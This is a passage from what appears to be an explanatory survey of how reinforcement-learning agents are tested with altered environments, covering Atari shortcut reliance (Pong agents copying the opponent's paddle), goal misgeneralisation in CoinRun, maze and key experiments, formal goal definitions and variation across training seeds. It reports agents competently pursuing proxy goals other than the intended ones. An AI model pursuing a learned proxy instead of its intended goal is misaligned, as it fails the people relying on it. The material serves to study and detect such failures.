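| Pong: opponent freezes | −20.6 → −20.6 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 1.3 → 1.0 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks aligned and still | 71 → 7.5 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Space Invaders: shields 3 pixels to the right | 138 → 126 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

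Freeway is the clearest case because players score only by crossing the road, and the cars are just obstacles. People doubled their score when the traffic was stopped, while the four algorithms not in the table scored between 0 and 0.4. But in another variant with stopped cars, labelled "edge", PPO scored 39 and IMPALA only 11, the reverse of their ranking in the table. In Space Invaders, people often don't notice that the shields have moved, but the score of DQN, an older algorithm, fell from 4,173 to 475.

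Agents sometimes score higher when a game is made easier. In StarGunner, a shooting game, IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000 when the flying enemies stood still. But IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that people also played, and the other algorithms lost more.

To compare games with different scales, Blüml and colleagues subtract the random floor $R$ from each score $M$ and calculate the relative change:

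$$PC = \frac{(M_c - R_c) - (M_b - R_b)}{|M_b - R_b|}.$$

In Pong, this gives −85% for PPO and +55% for people. The human gain is only 3 points from a very low starting score, and the confidence intervals for the two human scores overlap. On the changed game, people scored only about 3 points higher than PPO. The comparison shows that the change hurt the agent and not the people, but it is weak evidence of who plays better.

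The human data come from 128 people, each assigned to one game. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the variant for 15. Scores were higher on the variant in 13 of the 15 games. They were slightly lower on Bank Heist, where the variant adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and about a third lower on Ms. Pac-Man, where the smaller 2024 group had improved. Everyone played the variant last, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The information page for Freeway also told players that all the cars had stopped. People could keep learning during the test, while the agents' weights were frozen. The study is therefore good evidence that most of the variants are no harder for a player who can adapt, but it doesn't compare how well people and agents adapt under equal conditions.

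### The opponent's paddle

Researchers froze the opponent in Pong because they suspected that agents were relying on its paddle. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents whose decisions a person can read. Each agent lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them, such as distances and speeds, and chooses an action with a *decision tree*, a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The trees for Pong revealed that the agents were using the position of the opponent's paddle to place their own.

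This works because the opponent's program moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball. The opponent's height is therefore almost as informative as the ball's, and an agent that copies it will usually hit the ball. Ordinary play never penalises this shortcut. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's choice, didn't reveal it either. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, just as they would for an agent playing as expected.

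The group's two tests break the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball. One hides the opponent while it goes on playing, and the standard network then fails to catch the ball. The other, the "lazy enemy" of the tables above, holds the opponent still while the ball travels towards the agent. The program has to overwrite memory cell 21 to do this. Cell 50 also holds the paddle's position, but changing it has no effect, and the game restores the old value at the next step. An agent that copies the frozen paddle waits at the height from which the ball was hit, and the ball usually arrives somewhere else.

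The agent is competently pursuing a proxy goal if it keeps its paddle level with the frozen one, and has suffered a capability failure if it drifts about. The scores alone do not distinguish these failures, but recording the distance between the two paddles would, as the last column did for the corner-seeking mouse.

Agents depend on the opponent to different degrees. IMPALA lost only 3 points, and a PPO agent that saw masks of the objects instead of the raw picture fell from 18 to 12. Delfosse and colleagues corrected their readable agents by removing the opponent's position from the relations available to the tree, which forced the agents to use the ball.

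### Reading the next test from a tree

A tester can use a decision tree to choose which changes to try. If the tree uses something that shouldn't matter, the tester can alter it, as with the paddle. The tester can also move something that should matter but that the tree doesn't use, and see whether the behaviour changes.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) describes an agent whose rules omitted part of its task, in a case study that first appeared in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024). The task was DistShift, a small grid world in which the agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal square. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The trained agent solved the task consistently. It chose its actions with a decision tree, which checked whether certain objects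 were on certain squares near the agent. These checks amounted to a rule to keep an empty square on the left, which made the agent follow the wall, and a rule not to step into lava. The tree had no rule for finding the goal or getting around lava.

This predicts that the agent will fail if the goal or the lava moves, and it did get stuck in Marton's altered grids. Neural-network policies trained on the same task failed in the same way, but nobody could have predicted that by reading them. After retraining with random positions, the tree learned to recognise the goal and walk to it. The case study illustrates the method with example grids but doesn't report a success rate.

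The prediction is only as good as the match between the tree and the policy. A common approach is to train a neural network and then fit a tree to its choices, but the tree can behave differently from the network. In another grid world with lava, a network averaged a return of 0.76, while a small tree copied from it averaged only 0.46. Marton avoids this problem by training the tree itself, so the tree is the policy. His trees averaged about 50 nodes in a set of standard control tasks. The larger copied trees had nearly 300, which makes them hard to read.

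### Amidar and states out of reach

Interventions of this kind go back to *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which rebuilt Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The player earns points for covering each of 88 line segments while avoiding five enemies. *Toybox* (2019) offers three rebuilt Atari games for the same kind of experiment.

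Witty's group sorted the states of a game by whether and how an agent could reach them. *On-policy* states are those the agent reaches when it plays from the normal start. *Off-policy* states are those that some other way of playing would reach. *Unreachable* states are valid positions that no sequence of moves from the normal start can produce, such as an opening board with one segment already filled.

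To create off-policy states, the group let people or other agents play the first part of a game, or inserted 10 or 20 random moves, before the tested agent took over. To create unreachable states, they changed one thing at a time before play began: they removed one to four enemies, moved an enemy along its path, added a segment, filled one to four segments or moved the player's starting point.

The tested agent performed worst with filled segments and new starting points. It mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it covered a single segment. In one example, filling one segment in advance cut its reward by a factor of ten, even though the board was closer to completion. The agent chose its moves by estimating future reward, which it always overestimated in off-policy and unreachable states.

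Witty and colleagues also checked difficulty by training a new agent on each kind of change. These agents earned 90% of the normal reward with random starting points and 77% with filled segments, so good play was possible in both. With enemies removed, the new agent earned only 14%, although fewer enemies should make the game easier. As in Kangaroo, a low score after retraining may mean that the training failed rather than that the game is hard.

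### What one fixed game can teach

Each of these agents trained on a single game that hardly varied, and was not rewarded for coping with anything else. *ToyBox* (2018), an earlier paper on the same suite, notes that agents are often deployed in the same environment they trained in. If Pong never changes, copying the opponent's paddle is a good way to win. Atari agents also have far less variety to learn from than even the CoinRun agents with only 100 training levels.

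Blüml and colleagues reply that the creators of DQN did promise more, because their 2015 paper described agents that must "generalize past experience to new situations". But the objection does weaken sweeping conclusions about the algorithms. PPO does well against the frozen opponent when trained against it. In Amidar, starting each training game with 50 random moves nearly doubled the agent's reward in unreachable states. Both results suggest that much of the problem comes from what the agents experience in training.

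The objection doesn't affect what the tests reveal about a particular checkpoint. For most of the tested checkpoints, the frozen paddle rules out skill at following the ball as the explanation for a score of 18 in ordinary Pong. This conclusion is strong because the tester altered a cue that the tree had already identified as suspect. For most other games in the 2025 study, the only evidence of a shortcut is the drop in score. Delfosse and colleagues note that, for their rewritten games, minor differences in implementation prevent policies from transferring directly between two versions of the same game. A drop after recolouring a paddle or removing an enemy may therefore mean that the agent relied on that feature, or only that the screen no longer looked familiar.

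## Moving the coin, the cheese and the keys

A tester can move the object that earns the reward and record where the agent goes, which gives more information than a score alone. If the agent still dodges enemies and crosses gaps but keeps ending up in the same wrong place, that place is a clue to the goal it learned.

The best-known experiments of this kind are by Langosco and colleagues. In an early version of their paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues called the outcome an "objective robustness failure". They later adopted the term "goal misgeneralisation", which Rohin Shah of DeepMind had proposed.

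The experiments used adapted versions of three Procgen games and agents trained with PPO, normally for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. Cobbe and colleagues had almost closed the generalisation gap in CoinRun with 16,000 levels, so new layouts alone should reduce these agents' performance only slightly. The tests combined new layouts with one further change.

| Game | In every training level | Change in the test | What the agent did | Inferred proxy goal |
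|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the far right end | Coin in a random reachable place | Cleared the obstacles and usually ran past the coin to the end | Reach the right-hand end |
| Maze | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner | Reach that corner |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest | Collect as many keys as possible, with occasional visits to chests |

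### Counting accidental coins

The moved coin often lies on the way to the right-hand end, so an agent that ignores it will still often run into it and earn the full reward. An *invisible-coin baseline* measures how often this happens. The tester runs the same checkpoint on levels where the coin still gives the reward on contact but doesn't appear in the image. The agent can't aim for the coin, so it collects it only by accident. If $c$ is the collection rate with a visible coin and $c_0$ the rate with an invisible one, then $c - c_0$ is the effect of seeing the coin.

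In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) used this baseline when they repeated Langosco and colleagues' coin experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. They trained agents from 10 seeds, kept the best checkpoint from each and tested it on 1,000 episodes. Agents that had trained with the coin at the end earned nearly the same reward whether the moved coin was visible or not. In theory, the coin could attract the agent on some levels and distract it on others, with the effects cancelling out in the average, but the result rules out an agent that generally goes for the coin.

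A collection rate without a baseline can look much better than it is. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on *CoinRun* levels with the coin at the end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, and a simple script that randomly alternated between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%. The agent's rate therefore doesn't show that it went for the coin more often than not.

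The script is a different kind of baseline from the invisible coin, because it changes the player as well as removing any interest in the coin. If $b$ is its collection rate, then

$$c - b = (c - c_0) + (c_0 - b).$$

The last term is a difference in skill. A trained agent has learned to avoid monsters and lava, so it survives longer and bumps into more coins. Armstrong and colleagues think this could plausibly account for the whole 3.63 points, but they did not measure $c_0$. If the script also played 50,000 levels, the 95% interval for the difference is about 0.6 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Running more levels would not show how much of the difference comes from skill and how much from an interest in the coin.

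They looked at the agent's behaviour instead. In one level, it reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping there, with the coin visible on the ground behind it. An agent pursuing the coin would have turned back.

The same paper shows that much higher scores were possible. Armstrong and colleagues tested ACE, a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI, where some of them worked. ACE compared unrewarded images from 50 test levels with images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. In the main version, a person chose between the two after seeing an example image of each. The agent then trained on the test levels for another 100,000 steps with the chosen function as its reward, and collected the coin in 71.70% of new levels. The standard agent's average regret is therefore at least 12.57 percentage points.

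The pair of games, with the coin at the end for training and in a random place for testing, has since become a common test bed. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), for example, uses it to test an agent that can ask for help when it is uncertain.

### A few coins in other places

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the coin in a random place 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the time, then tested each with the coin always in a random place. They separately counted how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and how often it died or got stuck before reaching either one.

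Agents ran past the coin less often as random coins became more common in training. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) includes the same chart, and a reader pointed out online that 2% random coins had already cut these failures to about a third. The reader also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the percentage rose. He suggested that these agents had learned that going right was not enough, but were not yet good enough at anything more complicated. Detours to coins may also be more dangerous than the direct route. The chart doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that fixing the goal can leave an agent with more capability failures than before.

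Shah and colleagues moved the coin a short distance in most of the training levels. They placed coins in steps of 10% of the level's length, so an agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% saw them in three horizontal positions, at 80, 90 and 100%. Training on those positions was enough for it to collect coins anywhere in the level. In the selected videos that accompany *Goal Misgeneralization*, both agents dodge monsters and obstacles equally well, but the one trained with the coin at the end misses the coin and earns nothing when time runs out, while the one trained with the coin in different positions gets it.

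In both experiments, slightly weakening the link between the coin and the end of the level greatly reduced the failure. How much variety an agent needs depends on the game and the training method, and the maze results are less clear.

### Cheese at a fork

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 agents on the maze game, one for each value of $n$ from 1 to 15. During training, the cheese appeared in a random open square within the top right $n \times n$ squares. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues later analysed these agents in detail in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023).

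Mini and colleagues selected mazes to avoid accidental successes. The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one direct route from the start to the cheese and one to the top right corner. In many mazes the two routes separate at a point they call the *decision square*, and an agent that goes straight to the corner can't touch the cheese on the way. From 10,000 mazes, they discarded those without a decision square and those with the cheese in the top right 5 × 5 region, which left 5,239.

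The two agents trained with the smallest regions, 1 × 1 and 2 × 2, did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 squares. This fits the proxy goal in the table. But the agent trained with a 5 × 5 region reached the cheese in 71.4% of the selected mazes. In some of the others it went towards the corner, and in some it reached neither the corner nor the cheese. It had learned something more complicated than "go to the corner" or "go to the cheese".

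Its choices were also fairly predictable. Mini and colleagues fitted a statistical model that used only three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The model predicted correctly in 82.4% of mazes whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The shorter each distance was, the more likely the agent was to reach the cheese.

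The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese mattered even after controlling for the number of steps. The choices of a reward-maximising policy would depend only on the steps, because cheese just behind a wall may be a long walk away. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent pursues different goals in different circumstances, and that seeing nearby cheese activates its pursuit of cheese. A tester who always placed the cheese close to the fork would therefore probably infer that the agent seeks cheese, while one who always placed it far away might infer from the same checkpoint that it seeks the corner.

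Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 channels at one layer of the network seemed to track the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. The most probable move at the decision square changed in 40% of the mazes when the cheese was in a different position in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same position. The network therefore represents where the cheese is, and this affects the agent's moves, although the agent sometimes walks away from the cheese.

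Koch and colleagues suggest that training favours the corner over the cheese because "move as far right as possible" is a particularly simple rule in terms of actions, whereas finding a coin or a piece of cheese requires recognising an object. To remove this advantage, they also built a maze in which an agent had to choose between two visual cues, colour and shape.

### Too many keys

During training, reaching the coin or the cheese always coincided with another goal that the agent could learn instead. The keys experiment adapts Procgen's Heist game, based on an idea of Matthew Barnett's. It differs from the other two because the agent needs keys to earn reward. The agent picks up a key by touching it and uses one up each time it opens a chest, and only opening chests earns reward. With $K$ keys and $C$ chests, it can open at most $\min(K, C)$ chests.

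In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test reversed this ratio, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top right of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode there with chests unopened. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to value keys because they give more frequent feedback than chests, and because collecting them was associated with reward in training.

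The evidence for this proxy goal is weaker than for the other two. The reader who commented on the coin chart proposed another description, "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". A policy that does this opens as many chests as possible in training, and also in the test if it has enough time, but it opens them later than necessary. The discount factor in these experiments was $\gamma = 0.999$, so delaying a chest by 100 steps reduces its value by about 10% ($0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$). An agent that really preferred keys to chests could lose far more than that.

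A tester could tell the two descriptions apart by giving the agent plenty of time and counting the chests it leaves closed while carrying keys. In some episodes, the agent got stuck below its own inventory. This fits a preference for keys, but it could also happen because the agent fails to distinguish the inventory display from keys in the maze, which would be a perceptual error and so closer to a capability failure.

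When Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the task, they also found it hard to define a proxy goal for keys and chests, and instead recorded the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. Their distinguishing levels had at most three reachable chests, so a mouse with more than three keys was clearly collecting too many.

### Through the wall

"Reach the right-hand end" is ambiguous. In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that keeps moving right and an agent that heads for the end wall both finish at the wall. Langosco and colleagues separated these goals by letting the agent walk through the wall. An agent aiming for the wall should stop there or return after passing through. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and carried on to the right in all of them. If these cases are independent, the rule of three limits the probability of any other outcome to about 2.6%, for this checkpoint and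 this kind of level.

The result is surprising because another part of the same network does favour the wall. PPO trains two outputs together. The *actor* is the policy, which chooses the moves. The *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come, and the training algorithm uses these estimates to calculate whether a move turned out better or worse than expected. In a test, the actor chooses moves without using the critic's estimates.

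Langosco and colleagues recorded the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. As with the Heist scores, this doesn't prove that the coin has no effect. jbkjr and Langosco plotted the estimate over one episode and thought it might react to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the far wall.

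In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent passed through, and the agent then moved on into places with lower estimates. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different proxies for the coin from the same training, with the actor moving right and the critic valuing being at the wall. Langosco and colleagues warn that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralisation even if the critic had learned to value the right thing. The mismatch also means a tester can't infer an agent's goal from its critic.

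Analysing a network only on its training levels can mislead in a similar way. *Understanding RL Vision*, an earlier study of a CoinRun agent, found a feature that detected coins, and the network seemed to assign value to them. When jbkjr and Langosco ran that published agent with the coin moved, it too ignored the coin and ran to the end, and the coin generally no longer received positive value. Jacob Hilton, who worked on the earlier study, agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. But he pointed out that it had trained on an older version of CoinRun with slightly different graphics. The test therefore changed the look of the game as well as the position of the coin, so differences in the network's features may not be due to the coin's position alone.

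The permeable wall test also leaves open whether "moves right" describes a goal or a habit, such as pressing the right button and jumping whenever something is in the way. Armstrong and colleagues' script has only a habit, and it collected nearly as many coins as their trained agent. Anyone who says that an agent pursues the wrong goal needs some way to tell a goal from a habit.

### Agents and devices

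*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes that a system has a goal if describing it that way helps to predict what it does, even if nothing inside the system represents the goal. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can explain the same system either mechanically or by its goals, and that one explanation is often much more useful than the other. We can say a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground, but Newtonian physics predicts its path more easily. A Go-playing network that only maps positions to moves is also a mechanism, but saying that it wants to win explains its play better than listing its millions of weights.

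Orseau and colleagues turned this into a comparison of probabilities. Let $\tau$ be a *trajectory*, the sequence of moves and observations in one episode. An *agent*, in their sense, tries to maximise some reward function $R$ and makes mistakes at a rate $\varepsilon$. A *device* reacts to its immediate surroundings by a fixed rule $d$, also with mistakes. In the version that Langosco and colleagues used, the probability of the trajectory under each model is an average over all goals or rules and all error rates:

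$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R \eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\int_0^1 p_\varepsilon(\tau\mid R)\,d\varepsilon, \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)\int_0^1 p_\varepsilon(\tau\mid d)\,d\varepsilon.$$

The weights $\eta$ are *priors*, which state how plausible each goal or rule is before anyone has seen the trajectory. If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

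$$P(\text{agt}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

Langosco and colleagues say a policy has undergone goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the test environment is low and the agent model explains its trajectories there better than the device model does. If the reward is low but the device model explains the trajectories better, they call it a capability failure.

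In an invented example, something walks 19 steps to the right along a corridor and reaches the closed end. One of four candidate goals is at that end, and the other three are behind the starting point. If the goal is at the end, all 19 steps are correct. Their probability is $(1-\varepsilon)^{19}$, which averages to 1/20 over all error rates. The other three goals contribute almost nothing, so multiplying by the prior of 1/4 gives $p_{\text{agt}} = 1/80$.

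For the device, Orseau and colleagues' experiments use a model that knows only what is in the next square and what the last move was. Here the square ahead is always empty and the last move was always to the right. The model allows any set of probabilities for the four possible moves in that situation, and averaging over all of them gives

$$p_{\text{dev}} = \frac{3!\,19!}{22!} = \frac{1}{1540}.$$

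The probability that the walker is an agent is then 1540/1620, or 95%.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving through a small grid with four coloured balloons as the candidate goals. The method classified the triangle as an agent when it went straight to a balloon, and even when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. The method classified the triangle as a device when it ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall. The wall-follower from the Procgen mazes might therefore count as a device, even though it eventually finds the cheese in any maze without loops.

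### The gridworld table

Orseau applied the method to Langosco and colleagues' definition in a 20 × 20 grid. The trajectories came from scripts that imitate four policies, which makes the correct answers known in advance. Each script starts from a random square:

- *In distribution*: it takes the shortest path to the goal, which is in its usual place.
- *Goal misgeneralisation*: the goal has moved, but it still takes the shortest path to the usual place.
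- *Capability failure*: it knows only one memorised route to the goal. It moves at random for 50 steps, unless it happens to cross that route, in which case it follows the route to the end.
- *Robust*: the goal has moved, and it takes the shortest path to the new place.

The first two columns of figures give negative natural logarithms, so a smaller number means that the model explains the trajectory better.

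| Trajectory | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the misgeneralising script, the difference of 15.9 makes its trajectories about $e^{15.9}$, or eight million, times more probable under the agent model than under the device model. For the capability failure, the trajectory is about 14 times more probable under the device model. Both models fit that trajectory badly, because random moves are hard to predict from either a goal or a rule.

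A misgeneralising policy and a robust one both move purposefully, so the last column can't distinguish them, but their rewards can. The definition therefore needs both measurements, as in the invented cheese maze.

### Where the definition runs into trouble

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a useful prior over goals is generally hard. The corridor example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the corridor leads out of a large room, and the candidate goals are the end of the corridor and each of 399 squares in the room. The prior for the correct goal falls from 1/4 to 1/400, so $p_{\text{agt}}$ falls to 1/8000, and the probability that the walker is an agent drops from 95% to 16%, even though its behaviour is the same. A longer trajectory would eventually outweigh the prior in this example, but if a prior leaves out the policy's real goal, no amount of further data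 may correct the error.

The prior must also specify whether a goal can change during an episode. In one of Orseau and colleagues' trajectories, the triangle heads for one balloon and then switches to another. The path's negative log probability, where lower means a better fit, is 64.5 under the device model, 92.1 under an agent model with a single fixed goal, and 30.3 under an agent model that can switch goals. Whether the observer attributes the path to a device or an agent therefore depends on whether the prior allows goal changes. Langosco and colleagues did not allow for them in their gridworld. The choice would matter for the agent that goes from key to key and then to the chests.

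The calculation would also take an impractical amount of computing in large environments. In the gridworld, a computer can list every square as a possible goal and work out the best route to each. For CoinRun, it would need a list of every goal that an agent might have and a nearly optimal policy for each one. The formal definition has therefore been of little use for the trained agents that inspired it. The evidence that they pursue the wrong goal comes from recorded behaviour, baselines and further tests like the permeable wall.

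Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that needs no prior. They call a goal consistent with a policy's behaviour if the policy performs the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the policy's behaviour in the test is consistent with some other goal but not with the intended one, even though the policy is capable of achieving the intended goal there. They provisionally count a policy as capable of a task if it could learn the task with little extra training, compared with learning from scratch.

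This extra condition can change how a failure is classified. Suppose a CoinRun agent had never learned to turn round and jump to a platform on its left, and it ran past a coin on such a platform to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues' definition could count this as goal misgeneralisation, but Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure. Armstrong and colleagues' experiment gives some indication of which description fits the coin agent. Their ACE agent needed only 100,000 further steps, compared with 200 million for the standard agent's training. It then collected far more of the moved coins and turned back for one in the level where the standard agent had kept jumping at the wall.

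## Retraining the same agent with a different random seed

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They placed the line at random so that the agent couldn't learn to go to a fixed place instead. They then tested the agent with two new objects, a yellow gem that matched the old goal's colour and a red diagonal line that matched its shape. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, excluding those in which the only route to the gem ran through the line. They described their results as consistent across training seeds.

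Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this result by retraining the agent hundreds of times. They first found a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent sees it, and this erased the line in about half of 100 sampled levels and the gem in about a fifth. In many episodes the agent may have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line.

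They therefore built a simpler maze. It is always 5 × 5 squares and has no dead ends, so neither object can block the only route to the other. The objects have pure colours and stay visible after shrinking, and touching either one ends the episode. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours.

### A hundred agents on the same thousand levels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the training seed. Every agent then played the same 1,000 held-out maze levels, so differences in their results could not come from some agents getting easier levels.

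Each dot in the plot is one agent, with preference on one axis and competence on the other. Preference is the share of episodes in which the agent reached a given object first. Competence is the average episode length, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. Short episodes with an unintended preference indicate goal misgeneralisation, while long episodes indicate a capability failure.

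An agent that wants only the gem will not score 100% on this preference measure, because the line sometimes lies on its way. To find out how often, the pair used an invisible object, as in the coin experiments. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on the invisible object in about 20% of episodes. A full preference for the gem therefore shows up as 80%, a full preference for the line as 20%, and no preference as 50%. If an agent heads for the gem in a fraction $q$ of episodes and for the line in the rest, the expected share is

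$$0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.6q,$$

so a measured 65% corresponds to $q = 0.75$. Shares above 80% suggest that an agent is avoiding the other object. Some agents trained on a red line did this, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek think they may have taken lines of other colours for walls. The original 89% is not on this scale, because it leaves out the episodes with a blocked route.

With a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. With a green line instead of the red one, most agents were still competent, but many now preferred the line, while others kept choosing the gem. Agreement between training seeds on one pair of objects is therefore weak evidence of agreement on other pairs.

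### Yellow is red plus green

The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one for each of the colour channels red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the maximum value in the red and green channels and zero in the blue. On a black background, the objects look like this in the two channels that matter:

| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | Line | Line |
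| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

An agent can find the yellow line through the red or green channel, and the reward doesn't favour either. An agent that relies on the green channel can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and appears to care about colour. If the tester swaps in a green line, both objects are equally bright in that channel, but only the line has the familiar shape. The same agent may then choose the line and appear to care about shape. An agent that relies on the red channel would do the reverse.

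In the first experiment, the results for the red and green lines did not mirror each other as closely. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the background textures, whose colours are unevenly spread over the three channels. They trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results for the two lines became much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, which differ only in channel, these agents split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests they had learned to use both channels.

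If the channel explains the choice between colour and shape, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. A linear regression across the 100 agents confirmed this, with an $R^2$ of 0.56, so one preference accounts for 56% of the variation between agents in the other. Chance in the test explains little of the remaining 44%, since 1,000 episodes determine each agent's share to within about 3 percentage points. A straight line may fit poorly if the relationship flattens out near 20% and 80%, but at least one agent also does not fit the channel explanation. Agent-8894, named after its training seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that used only the green channel would not have seen the red line and would have taken the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that this agent learned both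 shape and colour, and gives more weight to shape.

The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel is useful. A yellow line looks identical to the training goal in that channel, so the agents should have preferred it to a red gem. About half of them pursued the gem instead, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

### Many solutions with the same training score

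D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Training then picks one more or less arbitrarily. They contrast this with cases where the training score rewards the wrong behaviour. One skin-lesion classifier, for example, relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so a model that ignored them could have scored worse. Such a defect should appear in every training run, whereas defects from underspecification can differ between runs.

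Agents trained with different seeds can still behave alike, however. CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level is underspecified too, yet Langosco and colleagues' agents consistently ran right, presumably because that rule is easier to learn.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The spread depended strongly on the alteration and was only 0.3 points for changes in brightness. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which classifiers would be most accurate on altered ones.

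Differences can be much larger in language tasks. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second does not follow from the first.

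### One agent in 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for rarer differences by training 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is visible in all three channels, so agents can learn the task in more ways. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels for each pair.

Of the 512 agents, only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Two agents had no preference between the white line they had trained on and a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Agent-2875 did worse than random moves when both lines used a single channel.

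The pair searched for such cases with several statistical tools, and with 22 measurements per agent, some agents are bound to look unusual in some respect. They dismiss one of their finds, a slight circular preference among three colours, as almost certainly a statistical artefact. Agent-439's preference was strong over 1,000 levels, so it is not that kind of artefact. It is much less certain how often such agents occur, because one case in 512 gives a 95% Wilson interval from about 1 in 2,900 to 1 in 91.

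If a behaviour appears in a fraction $p$ of training runs, a study with $n$ independent training seeds misses it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 1/500$, this probability is 99.0% with 5 seeds and 98.0% with 10.

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Missed with 5 seeds | Missed with 10 seeds | Missed with 100 seeds | Seeds for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 33% | 11% | under 0.1% | 14 |
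| 1 in 20 | 77% | 60% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1 in 500 | 99% | 98% | 82% | 1,497 |

These figures assume that the tester would recognise the behaviour in any agent that had it. Agent-439 stood out on only one of 11 pairs, and a study without that pair would have missed the behaviour however many seeds it used. By the same calculation, if ten training runs all behave alike, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that would behave differently is 26%. With five runs, it is 45%.

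### Seeds for comparing averages

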